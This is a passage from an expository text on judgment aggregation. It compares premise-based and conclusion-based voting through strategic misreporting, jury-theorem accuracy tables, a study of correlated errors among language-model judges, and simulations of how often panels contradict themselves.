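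Pettit's defence of the premise-based procedure has an answer to this, since the court could at least state its grounds and the defendant could contest them. But if the defendant appealed to the same three judges, he would find that none of them believed the argument against him. The difficulty is worse for an expert panel, because its report would attribute to the panel a conclusion that none of its members holds.

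The other main argument is that people can agree on what to do without agreeing on why. List gives the example of a legislature that unanimously wants to protect a natural habitat. One third of its members want this for scientific reasons, one third for religious reasons and one third for economic reasons, so each reason loses by two to one. If the legislature decided by voting on the reasons, it would reject a policy that everyone supports. Even if it could agree on a reason, stating it might do harm. A declaration that the habitat deserves protection out of respect for God's creation could alienate an atheist who was happy to vote to protect it.

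Defenders of the deliberative ideal reply that a majority may act on a passing mood, and that people who disagree with a verdict given without reasons have nothing to examine. This reply seems stronger for expert panels than for legislatures. Experts usually disagree about facts, so stating their reasons is less likely to offend anyone, and readers who doubt a particular premise can look for evidence about it. List thinks a group should probably vote on a supporting claim if it is clearly factual and not too hard to settle.

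He tests the two ideals on three cases with identical votes. In each case, three people accept the conclusion, each for a different reason, and a 2 to 1 majority rejects every reason.

- In the habitat case, he would have the legislature vote only on the policy.
- In a criminal trial, each judge thinks that the defendant committed one of three crimes, but they disagree about which. List would let the votes on the separate crimes decide, so the defendant goes free. A court has to say what someone is guilty of, and it should be especially careful not to punish the innocent.
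- In an appeal, each judge finds a different flaw in the original trial. List would give priority to the conclusion and grant a new trial, because refusing one to someone who deserves it is the worse mistake.

List concludes that the members' judgments alone do not determine what the group should decide. It also matters what the decision is for, who needs to see the reasons, and which mistake would be worse. On factual questions, a group should also consider which procedure is more likely to be right, and this depends on what its members judge well.

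These considerations matter most for groups that must act. The tenure committee has to say yes or no, while an advisory panel can publish its votes on the premises alongside its vote on the conclusion. Readers would then learn that most panelists accept each premise but most reject the conclusion, and that no single line of reasoning has majority support.

### Relabelling the premises

The result of the premise-based procedure depends on which claims count as premises. Dietrich and List describe three experts who judge three claims about 2050. The first is that greenhouse gas concentrations will exceed 650 parts per million, measured as carbon dioxide. The second is that if they do, the Arctic Ocean will be free of ice. The third is that the Arctic Ocean will be free of ice.

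| | Above 650 ppm? | If above 650 ppm, ice-free? | Ice-free? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Expert 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Expert 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes (2 to 1) | Yes (2 to 1) | No (2 to 1) |

If the panel treats the first two claims as premises, it concludes that the Arctic Ocean will be ice-free. It could instead start from the "if" claim and the majority view that the ocean will not be ice-free, and infer that concentrations will stay at or below 650 parts per million. Both inferences are valid, and each premise has the support of two of the three experts. Changing which claims count as premises therefore reverses the panel's verdicts on both the ice and concentrations.

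One argument for having the panel settle emissions first is that causes should come before effects. This works if the experts know more about emissions and their effects than about the ice. An expert with good independent evidence about the ice could reasonably argue from the ice back to emissions.

Replacing a premise can reverse the premise-based verdict even when the conclusion and the members' opinions stay the same. Suppose the tenure committee keeps its question about teaching but replaces the one about research with "Is the candidate either excellent at both or excellent at neither?" The candidate still deserves tenure exactly when the answer to both questions is yes, because someone who is excellent at teaching and meets the new criterion must also be excellent at research. Members 1 and 2 answer yes to the new question, and the other five, who think the candidate is excellent at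 exactly one of the two, answer no. The new premise fails by 5 to 2, so the committee denies tenure.

Because the new question is less natural than the old one, a committee would have good reason to prefer the original wording. But the two pairs of premises are logically equivalent, so the committee needs a reason other than logic for its choice. Merging the premises has the same effect. If the committee asked a single question, whether the candidate is excellent at both teaching and research, only two members would say yes, and the premise-based procedure would give the same answer as a vote on tenure.

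A conclusion vote avoids this problem because how a panel divides up an argument affects the count only if it changes what the members think of the conclusion.

### Misreporting

The committee reaches the verdicts above if its members report their judgments honestly. Under the premise-based procedure, some members can get the verdict they want by lying. Member 6 thinks the research excellent but the teaching not good enough, and so opposes tenure. If everyone is honest, the research premise passes by 4 to 3 and the candidate gets tenure. Member 6 can block tenure by pretending to think the research poor, which makes the premise fail by 4 to 3. Member 7 can do the same.

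Members 3, 4 and 5 also oppose tenure, but none of them can block it alone, because the teaching premise passes by 5 to 2. Two of them would have to reject that premise to block tenure. Members 1 and 2 want the candidate to get tenure, so they have no reason to lie.

#### When lying can help

Dietrich and List say that a member can manipulate the group's answer to a question if that answer differs from the member's own when the member is honest, but would match it if the member misreported some judgment. This definition does not refer to what members want. They prove (Theorem 1) that a rule that works for every consistent profile never allows manipulation exactly when it satisfies the independence condition and extra support for a claim never makes the group abandon it.

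If the decision on tenure depends on the votes about research, a member can change it by lying about research. Members do best by stating their real view on tenure when the decision depends only on the votes about tenure, a condition called independence, and more support can only help. The conclusion-based procedure meets both conditions because members vote only on tenure. The premise-based procedure violates independence, as do rules that choose the consistent set of judgments closest to the members' votes.

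Their Theorem 2 applies to groups whose questions are path-connected, such as a committee that votes on the connection rule as well as on the premises and the conclusion. It covers rules that work for every consistent profile, always answer every question consistently, and allow the group to either accept or reject each claim that could be true or false. Among these rules, only dictatorships never allow manipulation. The theorem does not apply to the conclusion-based procedure because that procedure leaves the premises unanswered.

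If the members take the connection rule as given, the veto rule is another solution. It accepts a claim only when every member does, so it meets both conditions of Theorem 1. Under this rule, the tenure committee rejects both premises and denies tenure. Member 6 gains nothing by lying, but the committee officially judges the candidate excellent at neither teaching nor research, which no member believes.

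In 2026 Dietrich and List extended these results to numerical answers. They say that a member can manipulate such an answer if misreporting moves the group's answer towards the member's own. Suppose three experts estimate a quantity as 10, 20 and 30, and the panel takes the average, which is 20. The expert who believes 30 can report 60 instead and raise the average to 30. If the panel used the median, its answer would stay at 20.

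Their Theorem 2 states that if a rule works for every consistent profile and never allows manipulation, it must meet the independence condition and reinforcement monotonicity, which requires the group's answers to stay the same if one more member adopts them. Averaging violates reinforcement monotonicity. The two conditions are not quite sufficient, because a rule must also respond in the right direction when a member changes an estimate.

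Combining this with the earlier impossibility theorem gives their Theorem 3. For any non-simple problem, no rule can at once work for every consistent profile, always give consistent answers, treat members equally, treat two competing sets of answers alike, and never allow manipulation. The theorem applies to the tenure committee even when its members take the connection rule as given. The veto rule favours rejection over acceptance, so it is not a counterexample.

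#### When members would want to lie

Members who can manipulate the result won't necessarily want to. Member 6 can block tenure only by making the committee record that the research is not excellent, which Member 6 believes is false. Dietrich and List (2007) call members reason-oriented if they care first about the group's answers on the premises, and outcome-oriented if they care first about its answer on the conclusion. Reason-oriented members have no incentive to lie under the premise-based procedure, because it settles each premise by a separate majority vote and an honest vote gives them the best chance of getting the answer they want.

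Endriss and colleagues instead assume that members want the group's answers to differ from their own on as few questions as possible. Member 6 would then gain nothing by lying, because the committee's answers would differ from Member 6's own views on two questions either way. They would differ on teaching and tenure if Member 6 is honest, and on teaching and research if Member 6 lies. Member 6 therefore has an incentive to lie only when he or she cares more about tenure than about research.

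Outcome-oriented members can accept every premise if they accept the conclusion and reject every premise if they don't. On the tenure committee, Members 1 and 2 would accept both premises and the other five would reject both. Each premise would then fail by 5 to 2, and the committee would deny tenure. Dietrich and List prove that if all members follow this strategy, the premise-based procedure always gives the same verdict as the conclusion-based one. But the committee's record would show that only two of its seven members think the teaching is excellent, when five do.

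Several things might discourage such behaviour. Dietrich and List (2026) point out that members may not know how others will vote, and may care about being truthful. Endriss and colleagues prove that working out whether a member can gain by misreporting under the premise-based procedure is NP-complete, which means no known method can do it quickly in every case. But neither lack of information nor computational difficulty offers much protection in a case like the tenure committee's, because a member who cares only about stopping tenure can deny both premises, which may block tenure and cannot make it more likely.

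List is more hopeful about open discussion. A member who has praised the candidate's research in a meeting would find it awkward to vote against it, and people who talk to one another may come to care more about the group's reasons. He calls it speculation that public discussion makes members reason-oriented. If this is right, the premise-based procedure works best where members explain their votes to one another and is most vulnerable where they submit anonymous forms.

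Discussion and secrecy don't change the incentives under the conclusion-based procedure, since a member who opposes tenure can do no better than vote against it. Asking members for their reasons afterwards brings back some incentive to misreport. Pigozzi and colleagues prove that under their procedure, members can't get the group to adopt their whole set of answers on the premises by submitting a different set that supports the same conclusion. But a member who cares especially about one premise can sometimes get the group to adopt their answer on it by misreporting their answer on another.

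## Which procedure reaches the right answer more often

On a factual question, a panel can choose between the two procedures by asking which is more likely to give the true answer. Most work on this starts from Condorcet's jury theorem, a result about majority votes on a single question.

Suppose an odd number of people vote on a yes-or-no question, and each has the same probability p of judging it correctly, called their competence, where p is above one half but below 1. Suppose also that their errors are independent, so that one member's mistake makes no other member's more or less likely. By the theorem, the majority is then more likely to be right than any single member, and its chance of being right approaches 1 as the group grows.

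With three members, the majority is right if exactly two or all three of them are right. This has probability M = p³ + 3p²(1 − p), which is 0.784 when each member's competence p is 0.7. At the same competence, M is about 0.922 for eleven members and 0.99999 for 101. If p is below one half, the majority becomes less likely to be right as the panel grows, and the majority of a large panel is almost certainly wrong.

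### Two premises and three members

*Democratic answers to complex questions* (Bovens and Rabinowicz, 2006) applied the theorem to conclusions that require two premises, such as the tenure committee's. In its model, each premise is true with probability q, independently of the other. Each member judges each premise correctly with probability p, whether the premise is true or false, and all these judgments are independent. Members accept the conclusion exactly when they accept both premises.

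The chance of a correct verdict depends on which premises are true.

| True premises | Panel is right, premise-based | One member is right about the conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Both | M² | p² |
| Exactly one | 1 − M(1 − M) | 1 − p(1 − p) |
| Neither | 1 − (1 − M)² | 1 − (1 − p)² |

If both premises are true, the panel must judge both correctly to reach the right answer. If exactly one is true, the panel goes wrong only by accepting both, which means it judges the true premise correctly and the false one incorrectly. If neither is true, it goes wrong only by misjudging both. A single member's chances follow the same pattern, with p in place of M. Putting the figure in the last column into the jury formula in place of p gives the panel's chances under the conclusion-based procedure.

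With three members, a competence of 0.7 and even odds on each premise, the results are as follows.

| True premises | Probability | Premise-based | Conclusion-based |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 25% | 61.5% | 48.5% |
| Exactly one | 50% | 83.1% | 88.6% |
| Neither | 25% | 95.3% | 97.7% |
| Overall | | 80.7% | 80.9% |

The two procedures reach the right answer almost equally often. The premise-based procedure is better at accepting true conclusions, and the conclusion-based procedure is better at rejecting false ones.

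The two procedures nearly tie because each is right about half the time when they disagree. They disagree in a three-member panel only when the members vote like the judges in the contract case, with each premise passing by 2 to 1. Since all members are equally competent, one vote in favour of each premise cancels the vote against, leaving the evidence of one member who is right 70% of the time. Each premise is therefore 70% likely to be true, and both are true with probability 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49.

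### Larger panels and longer arguments

With more members, the two procedures separate. The next table keeps the same competence and the same even odds.

| Members | Premise-based, overall | Conclusion-based, overall | Conclusion-based, when the conclusion is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 80.7% | 80.9% | 48.5% |
| 11 | 92.5% | 86.1% | 47.3% |
| 101 | over 99.99% | 85.5% | 42.0% |

A member accepts a true conclusion only by judging both premises correctly, which has probability 0.49. Since this is below one half, the jury theorem implies that adding members makes the majority less likely to accept a true conclusion. In the limit, the conclusion vote always rejects. It is then right 75% of the time, the same as a panel that ignored the evidence and always said no, because a conclusion that needs two premises with even odds is false that often.

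For an argument with k premises, a member accepts a true conclusion with probability p^k. A large panel that votes on the conclusion will accept a true one only if p^k exceeds one half.

| Number of premises | Competence needed on each premise |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.71 |
| 3 | 0.79 |
| 4 | 0.84 |
| 6 | 0.89 |
| 10 | 0.93 |
| 20 | 0.97 |

To reach the right conclusion, a large panel that votes on the premises needs only a competence above one half, however many premises there are. Smaller panels need a higher competence, because they must get every premise right. If all six premises of an argument are true and eleven members each have a competence of 0.7, the panel accepts the conclusion 61% of the time when it votes on the premises and less than 0.1% of the time when it votes on the conclusion. Voting on the premises also leads the panel to accept false conclusions more often. If exactly one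 of the six premises is false, the panel accepts the conclusion about 5% of the time when it votes on the premises and almost never when it votes on the conclusion.

The two procedures can have similar overall accuracy despite this difference. If each of six premises is as likely to be true as false, the conclusion is true in only one of 64 cases. The eleven-member panel is then right 98.8% of the time under the premise-based procedure and 98.4% under the conclusion-based one, even though the latter misses nearly every true conclusion.

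In the six-member panel described at the start, every premise passes by five votes to one and all six members reject the conclusion. If each member's competence is 0.7, each vote multiplies or divides the odds on a premise by 7/3. A margin of four votes therefore turns even odds into odds of about 30 to 1, and the probability that all six premises are true is 82%. On these assumptions, the conclusion is probably true even though every member rejects it, because each member has probably made a mistake about a different premise and been outvoted by the other five.

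When any one premise is enough to establish the conclusion, the conclusion-based procedure errs in the opposite direction, toward accepting false conclusions. If six separate premises are all false, a member with a competence of 0.7 will wrongly accept at least one of them 88% of the time, so a large panel will vote for the false conclusion.

### Being right for the right reasons

A panel can reach the correct verdict even when it misjudges the premises. If a candidate is an excellent teacher but a poor researcher, and the committee finds the opposite, it correctly denies tenure but is wrong on both premises. In the three-member example, the premise-based procedure gives the right verdict 80.7% of the time, but the panel judges both premises correctly only 61.5% of the time.

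Bovens and Rabinowicz prove that the premise-based procedure is always better at reaching the right verdict for the right reasons. They count a conclusion vote as right for the right reasons when a majority of members each judge both premises correctly. Each premise then also has a correct majority, so the premise-based procedure succeeds too. But it can also succeed when different majorities are right about the two premises, as long as the judgments on them are not perfectly linked. With three members who each have a 70% chance of judging each premise correctly, the premise-based procedure succeeds 61.5% of the time and the conclusion vote 48.5%. With 101 members, the rates are over 99.99% and 42.0%.

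How much this matters depends on what the panel is for. If readers will use its findings on the separate premises, for example to decide which risk to reduce first, a correct verdict that rests on a wrong premise can mislead them. If they need only the verdict, only its reliability matters. Bovens and Rabinowicz note that some philosophers define knowledge as true belief reached by a reliable method. On that definition, a conclusion vote can sometimes be the better source of knowledge.

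### Where voting on the conclusion wins

Bovens and Rabinowicz find that, if only the verdict matters, the premise-based procedure is more accurate in most cases. The conclusion-based procedure tends to be more accurate when the panel is small, its members are not very competent and the premises are unlikely to be true. All three conditions make it more valuable to reject a false conclusion by luck.

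The conclusion vote can be more accurate than the premise-based procedure and still do worse than always saying no. With three members, a competence of 0.6 and even odds on each premise, the conclusion vote is right 73.4% of the time and the premise-based procedure 71.0%, while always saying no would be right 75% of the time. The conclusion vote beats the premise-based procedure here because it rejects more often.

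Alabert and Farré (2018), in *The doctrinal paradox*, measured how often each procedure rejects a true conclusion and how often it accepts a false one in the hardest case, when exactly one of the two premises is false. If these two error rates count equally, the premise-based procedure is better for every odd panel size from three upwards and every competence above one half. Weighting the rates equally is like assuming that the conclusion is true half the time, whereas even odds on each of two premises make it true only a quarter of the time. The result therefore need not conflict with Bovens and Rabinowicz's exceptions.

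The ranking can change if accepting a false conclusion is worse than rejecting a true one. For three members with competence p, Alabert and Farré show that the premise-based procedure is better exactly when false acceptances receive a share of the total weight below p. With a competence of 0.7, a three-member court that gave false acceptances 80% of the weight would do better to vote on the conclusion. For larger panels, the threshold is somewhat above p.

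Hartmann, Pigozzi and Sprenger (2009), in *Reliable Methods of Judgment Aggregation*, compare both procedures using one weighted rule. They start from the distance-based rule described earlier and multiply disagreements about the conclusion by a weight t. When t is 0, the rule gives the same verdicts as the premise-based procedure, and a large panel needs competence above 0.5 to recognise a true conclusion. When t is 1, the distance-based rule is unchanged, and the threshold is 0.618. As t grows without limit, the rule becomes a vote on the conclusion, and the threshold rises to 0.707.

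They present these thresholds as valid for any number of premises, but their proof uses p², the chance that a member accepts a true conclusion when there are two premises. With six premises, the same argument gives thresholds of 0.5, about 0.78 and about 0.89. The correction strengthens their main recommendation to give members' votes on the conclusion little weight.

Hartmann and colleagues also tested whether this recommendation survives changes to the model.

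- They made accepting a false conclusion costlier than rejecting a true one. With eleven members, two premises, and both p and q at 0.7, the premise-based procedure still came out best, even when a false acceptance lost as much as a correct verdict gained.
- They made the two premises more likely to be true or false together. In a panel of seven, low weights on the conclusion stayed ahead when competence was two-thirds, but a weight of about 1 did slightly better when it was 0.6.
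- They compared the procedures with an ideal outsider who knows p and q and calculates the probability of the conclusion from every vote. With eleven members and q at 0.7, the premise-based procedure came very close to this ideal.

In practice, an outsider would have to estimate the members' competence. Hartmann and colleagues found that overestimating it is safer than underestimating it, because an outsider who thinks the members extremely competent follows the majority on each premise. They suggest this may explain why people treat the reports of bodies such as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change almost as revealed truth. But this finding depends on the members making errors independently. If they share a mistake, an outsider who overrates them will adopt it with great confidence.

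### Members who vote strategically to find the truth

The analysis so far has assumed that members report what they believe. De Clippel and Eliaz (2015), in *Premise-based versus outcome-based information aggregation*, asked what happens when all members want the right verdict and vote however they think will best achieve it. Such members may vote against their own evidence, because a vote matters only when the others are almost evenly split, and that split is also evidence about the truth.

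De Clippel and Eliaz prove that premise voting can always match conclusion voting. For every equilibrium of the conclusion vote, meaning a set of voting plans in which no member would gain by changing only their own, premise voting has an equilibrium that produces the same verdicts. In it, each member reports premises that imply the yes or no they would have voted on the conclusion. The result holds for any rule connecting the premises to the conclusion and any majority requirement short of unanimity.

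Premise voting is sometimes strictly more accurate than conclusion voting. In one example, a conclusion is true when at least two of three premises are, and three members receive misleading evidence in one of the possible states of the world. Honest premise voting gives the wrong verdict 12.5% of the time, compared with 17.2% for the best possible plan for voting on the conclusion.

However, they show that strategic voting on the conclusion almost always leads large groups to the right verdict too. In the earlier example with two premises and a competence of 0.7, 49% of a large panel will believe the conclusion if it is true, but only 21% will if exactly one premise is true. Suppose everyone who believes the conclusion votes yes, and each of the others votes yes with probability one in five. Support is then about 59% when the conclusion is true and at most 37% when it is false, so the majority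 is right in both cases.

A large panel's votes on the conclusion therefore contain enough information to find the truth, but the honest version fails because it requires a majority to accept the conclusion. An analyst could solve the problem by lowering the threshold to 35%, but would need a good estimate of the members' competence and, with more premises, a bigger panel. With six premises, about 12% of the members would believe a true conclusion and 5% would believe a conclusion with one false premise, a difference too small to detect reliably with eleven votes.

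### When the assumptions fail

#### Premises of unequal difficulty

Members may judge some premises better than others. A large panel that votes on the premises recognises a true conclusion if its members' probability of judging correctly exceeds one half on every premise. A panel that votes on the conclusion needs the product of these probabilities to exceed one half, which is harder to achieve.

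Competence below one half on a single premise can reverse the advantage. Suppose members have a competence of 0.9 on five premises and 0.4 on the sixth, perhaps because the evidence on it is misleading. If the first five are true, a large panel using the premise-based procedure is always wrong, because it accepts the conclusion when the sixth premise is false and rejects it when the sixth is true. A conclusion vote rejects the conclusion in both cases, so it is wrong only when the conclusion is true.

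We cannot assume that competence is above one half. Romaniega Sancho (2021) argues in *On the probability of the Condorcet Jury Theorem* that, without evidence about voters' competence, we should expect large majorities almost surely not to be reliable. He proposes giving more weight to voters who score better on some measure of rationality, while guaranteeing everyone a minimum weight.

#### Direct evidence about the conclusion

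In Bovens and Rabinowicz's model, members know nothing about the conclusion beyond what their views on the premises imply. Real experts may know more, like the climate scientist in the earlier example who has independent evidence about Arctic ice. If each member could judge the conclusion directly with a competence of 0.7, a panel of 101 voting on it would be right over 99.99% of the time. The case for voting on the premises is therefore strongest when members have no other evidence about the conclusion.

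#### Shared evidence and misleading situations

Dietrich and List extend the jury theorem to several connected questions, including numerical ones, and to members who share evidence. They study the median rule, which is the same as majority voting on yes-or-no questions. They call members competent on a question if each has a more than 50% chance of not overestimating the true value and a more than 50% chance of not underestimating it. A member can meet this condition and still rarely give the exact value.

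Their Theorem 4 assumes that members are independent, equally good judges and competent on every question in every situation. As the group grows, the median rule's chance of being right on each question then rises and approaches 1. Because the true answers are consistent with one another, the risk that the group contradicts itself approaches 0.

This is consistent with the failure of the conclusion vote described above, because the theorem requires members to be competent on the conclusion as well as on the premises. A member who judges each of two premises correctly 70% of the time recognises a true conclusion only 49% of the time, so does not meet this requirement.

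Dietrich and List call the assumptions of Theorem 4 very unrealistic. Experts talk to one another and read the same studies, and evidence can mislead all of them at once. Their Theorem 5 therefore broadens the definition of a situation to include the members' shared influences as well as the true answers. Members need to be independent only once the situation is fixed. Their competence may fall below one half in some situations, as long as they tend to be competent. Members tend to be competent if a competence of, say, 0.7 is at least as likely as one of 0.3, and likewise for every pair of values equally far above and below one half.

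Under these weaker assumptions, the median rule still becomes more accurate as the group grows, but its accuracy no longer approaches 1 unless members are competent in every situation. Suppose each member has a 0.7 chance of judging a premise correctly in 80% of situations and a 0.3 chance in the other 20%. However large the panel, its majority on that premise cannot be right much more than 80% of the time. If this is true of six premises, and the misleading situations arise independently for each, a very large panel will recognise a true conclusion only 0.8⁶ ≈ 26% of the time. If the same situations mislead the panel on all six premises, it will do so 80% of the time.

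Dietrich and List conclude that voting on the premises gets them right reasonably often when members tend to be competent to judge them. This gives a panel reason to choose premises its members can judge well, which may not be the ones in the original argument.

#### A measured loss of independence

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how much shared errors reduce the value of a panel. The panel consisted of nine language models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3. In the main test, the models judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. Kohli used 1,000 items, each labelled by 100 people, and counted the most common human label as correct.

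Kohli estimated the number of independent votes that would carry the same information as the panel, using the formula k / (1 + (k − 1)c), where k is the number of judges and c is the average correlation between the errors of two judges. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.391, the result is 2.18. If the correlation stayed the same, adding more judges could not raise this above about 2.6.

The majority of the nine models was right on 72% of the items in the main test. Kohli simulated independent judges with the same individual error patterns, allowing for differences in item difficulty, and their majority was right about 94% of the time. On two similar datasets, the models' majority fell short of the simulated one by 14 and 8 percentage points. When all nine models agreed on an answer in the main test, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% for independent judges.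 The best single model did about as well as the whole panel on the main test and better on the other two datasets.

Variety among the judges helped little. In each of the three most strongly correlated pairs, the models came from different companies, and asking the models to reason step by step made their errors more alike. More sophisticated voting methods recovered at most 11% of the lost accuracy, except for one unstable method that recovered more on one dataset but did worse than majority voting on another.

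These models are no longer the strongest, and they answered short classification questions whose "correct" answers were majority opinions. Human experts may be less alike. Kohli estimated that ten human annotators were worth four to six independent votes on the same datasets, about twice as many as the models. Kohli did not compare premise voting with conclusion voting. But the premise-based procedure gains its advantage because large majorities correct individual mistakes, and they do this less well when members make the same mistakes.

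The result for the six-member panel depends heavily on whether the members' errors are independent. If they are, the five-to-one votes on each premise make the conclusion 82% likely, even though every member rejected it. By Kohli's formula, six judges whose errors were as correlated as those of the models would count as about two independent votes. A rough correction is to shrink each four-vote margin in the same proportion, to about 1.35 votes. This lowers the odds on each premise from about 30 to 1 to about 3 to 1, and the probability of the conclusion to 19%.

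## How often panels contradict themselves

Many groups vote in ways that would hide a discursive dilemma even if their members' opinions produced one. A panel that votes only on the conclusion, for example, never finds out whether it would have accepted the premises. Most estimates of how often dilemmas arise therefore come from calculations and simulations.

### Panel size and the spread of opinion

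In *Complex Collective Decisions and the Probability of Collective Inconsistencies*, List (2002) calculates the probability that a panel contradicts itself when it judges two premises and a conclusion that is true exactly when both premises are. A consistent member can accept both premises, only the first, only the second, or neither. List assigns each position a probability that is the same for every member and assumes that members form their opinions independently.

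On a panel of three, a dilemma requires one member who accepts both premises, one who accepts only the first, and one who accepts only the second, as in the contract case. Three people can fill these positions in six ways, so the risk is six times the product of the three probabilities. If all four positions, including accepting neither premise, are equally likely, the risk is 6 × 0.25³, or about 9%. For larger panels, List adds the probabilities of all profiles that produce a dilemma. The table gives the results for three distributions of opinion, with the probabilities in the order "both, only the first, only the second, neither".

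| Members | 25%, 25%, 25%, 25% | 55%, 20%, 20%, 5% | 33%, 33%, 33%, 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 9% | 13% | 22% |
| 11 | 22% | 30% | 62% |
| 31 | 25% | 28% | 91% |
| 51 | 25% | 24% | 98% |
| 101 | 25% | 16% | 99.9% |
| 1,001 | 25% | 0.1% | nearly 100% |

In the middle distribution, each member has a 75% chance of accepting any given premise and a 55% chance of accepting both. A very large panel will almost certainly accept the conclusion as well as the premises, so the risk of a dilemma tends to 0. In the last distribution, each member has a 66% chance of accepting any given premise but only a 33% chance of accepting the conclusion. A very large panel will almost certainly accept both premises and reject the conclusion, so the risk tends to 1.

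When all four positions are equally likely, the risk approaches one in four as the panel grows. Only about a quarter of a large panel accepts the conclusion, so it nearly always fails, but each premise has an independent, even chance of passing, so both pass a quarter of the time. By the same reasoning, the risk for six premises would approach one in 64. But a slight tilt in opinion can move the limit to 1 or 0. With three premises, there are eight possible positions, so each has a probability of 12.5% if all are equally likely. List shows that if the probability of accepting all three premises rises to 12.6% and the probability of rejecting all three falls to 12.4%, the risk tends to 1. If the two figures are swapped, it tends to 0.

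These limits are a poor guide to the risk in panels of ordinary size. Suppose each member has a 49% chance of accepting both premises, a 20% chance of accepting only the first, and a 20% chance of accepting only the second. As the panel grows, the risk of contradiction tends to 100%. If the 49% rises to 51% and the chance of accepting neither premise falls from 11% to 9%, the risk tends to zero. Yet with eleven members the two risks are 36% and 34%, and even with 101 members they are 58% and 42%.

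*The probability of inconsistencies in complex collective decisions* (List 2005), the published version of this work, suggests that the dilemma is likely under plausible conditions. The working paper's argument for this relies on the assumptions of the jury theorem. If both premises are true, and members judge each one better than chance but not very well, the risk of a dilemma tends to 1 as the panel grows. If either premise is false, the risk tends to 0. The result therefore supports a high risk for large panels that assess sound arguments, but not for large panels in general. The argument also assumes that a member who is right about one premise is no more likely to be right about the other. If members were always right about both or wrong about both, dilemmas would never occur.

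List contrasts this with the cycles in majority preferences that Condorcet discovered. Under a similarly weak assumption about voters' competence, the risk of a cycle tends to zero as the electorate grows, and List notes a striking lack of real examples of cycles. His evidence on dilemmas from real votes is a study by Brams, Kilgour and Zwicker of a 1990 referendum in California. Voters accepted two of three related environmental propositions and rejected the third, but fewer than 6% of the voters in the sample supported that combination. The result was consistent because no logical rule connected the propositions. But if voters had also been asked whether to adopt exactly that combination, they would presumably have said no, creating a dilemma.

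### Simulated panels with many connected questions

Experts often have to judge many arguments at once, and the conclusion of one may be a premise of another. Kopecky and Betz (2024), in *Inconsistent belief aggregation in diverse and polarised groups*, simulated panels of 51 members who answered yes or no to 20 questions. For each run, a program generated a set of arguments that connected the questions and chose members whose answers were consistent with every argument. It then took a majority vote on each question and checked whether the majority answers were also consistent with the arguments.

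Kopecky and Betz examined how the result depends on two kinds of disagreement, diversity and polarisation. To measure diversity, they grouped similar possible sets of answers into clusters and used the Gini–Simpson index, which is the probability that two randomly drawn members belong to different clusters. If two-thirds of a panel were in one cluster and one-third in another, the index would be 1 − (4/9 + 1/9), or 4/9. To measure polarisation, they counted the questions on which each pair of members disagreed and calculated how much these counts varied. Polarisation is highest when a panel splits into two camps whose members agree with one another on everything and with the other camp on nothing.

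The simulation ran 10,798 times with different levels of diversity and 10,722 times with different levels of polarisation. The table shows how often the majority answers were consistent.

| Score on the measure | Consistent, by diversity | Consistent, by polarisation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.25 | 95% | 92% |
| 0.25 to 0.50 | 82% | 28% |
| 0.50 to 0.75 | 44% | 30% |
| 0.75 to 1 | 29% | 79% |

The most diverse panels contradicted themselves in 71% of runs, compared with 21% for the most polarised panels. Moderately polarised panels contradicted themselves about as often as the most diverse ones.

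A panel's majority answers are consistent when more than half of its members agree with each other on every question, because the majority answers are then those members' own. This happened in only 2% of the runs on diversity and 15% of those on polarisation, so it probably explains little of the consistency of polarised or like-minded panels.

Kopecky and Betz think the main reason is that these panels contain large clusters of members who agree on many but not all questions. If more than half of a panel gives the same answers to twelve questions, those become the majority answers. These answers cannot contradict one another, because each member of the cluster is consistent and gives all twelve. Any contradiction must therefore involve at least one of the other eight questions. As diversity increases, the clusters become smaller and more numerous, and different coalitions decide different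 questions. The three majorities in the contract case are a small example.

#### Why more arguments did not help

One might expect more arguments to make a panel more consistent, since they rule out some of the ways its members can disagree. Twenty yes-or-no questions allow about a million sets of answers. The loosest sets of arguments in the simulation left 4,096 of these consistent, and the tightest left 16. A member could therefore answer about 12 questions freely in the loosest case, and about four in the tightest, before the arguments settled the rest.

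But the arguments limit the panel's consistent answers as well as the members'. A diverse panel has no large cluster to keep its majority answers consistent, so it depends partly on luck to reach a consistent set, and more arguments leave fewer such sets. Most of the diverse panels were still consistent under the loosest arguments, but a clear majority of the highly diverse ones contradicted themselves under the tightest. Few panels were highly diverse under the tightest arguments, because 16 sets of answers leave little room for diversity.

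This result applies only if the arguments allow more than one consistent view. If they allowed only one, every member would have to hold it, and so would the panel.

#### What the model leaves out

The simulated members answer every question, so the model fits a panel of experts with overlapping knowledge better than one drawn from several disciplines, whose members might abstain on questions outside their own field. The simulated members also agree about which arguments are valid, which real experts often don't. They have no degrees of belief and never change their minds. Kopecky and Betz examine only the vote that follows a discussion, but think some ways of deliberating might make consistency more likely.

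The percentages do not estimate how often real panels contradict themselves. Kopecky and Betz chose the members to cover the whole range of diversity and polarisation, whereas most panels drawn at random in their model would have had medium diversity and low polarisation. The test was also strict, because a single violated argument made all 20 answers count as inconsistent. A panel that assesses one argument has fewer opportunities to contradict itself.

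Inconsistency can be much rarer when members average their opinions instead of voting. *Probability of Inconsistencies in Theory Revision* (Wenmackers, Vanpoucke and Douven, 2012) models a group whose members can leave questions open and who each revise their view by averaging it only with the views of members who already think similarly. The chance that a member ends up with an inconsistent view after one round is always below 2%, and it falls as the group grows. This figure describes one person's revised view, so it does not conflict with the much higher rates for a whole panel's majority votes.

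For panels that do vote, Kopecky and Betz suggest two ways to give advice despite a contradiction. The panel can publish several sets of recommendations, each consistent and each representing some of its members, or it can limit its advice to the questions on which the majority answers are consistent. They think a panel that is more uniform than the evidence warrants also has a legitimacy problem, so they do not conclude that panels should avoid diversity.

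### Two cases from the US Supreme Court

Courts provide some of the clearest real examples because judges publish their reasons, so readers can reconstruct how each judge answered each question. In *Arizona v. Fulminante* (1991), the U.S. Supreme Court considered the case of a man sentenced to death in Arizona for murdering his stepdaughter. While in prison for another crime, he had confessed to a fellow inmate who offered him protection from other prisoners. The inmate was a paid FBI informant.

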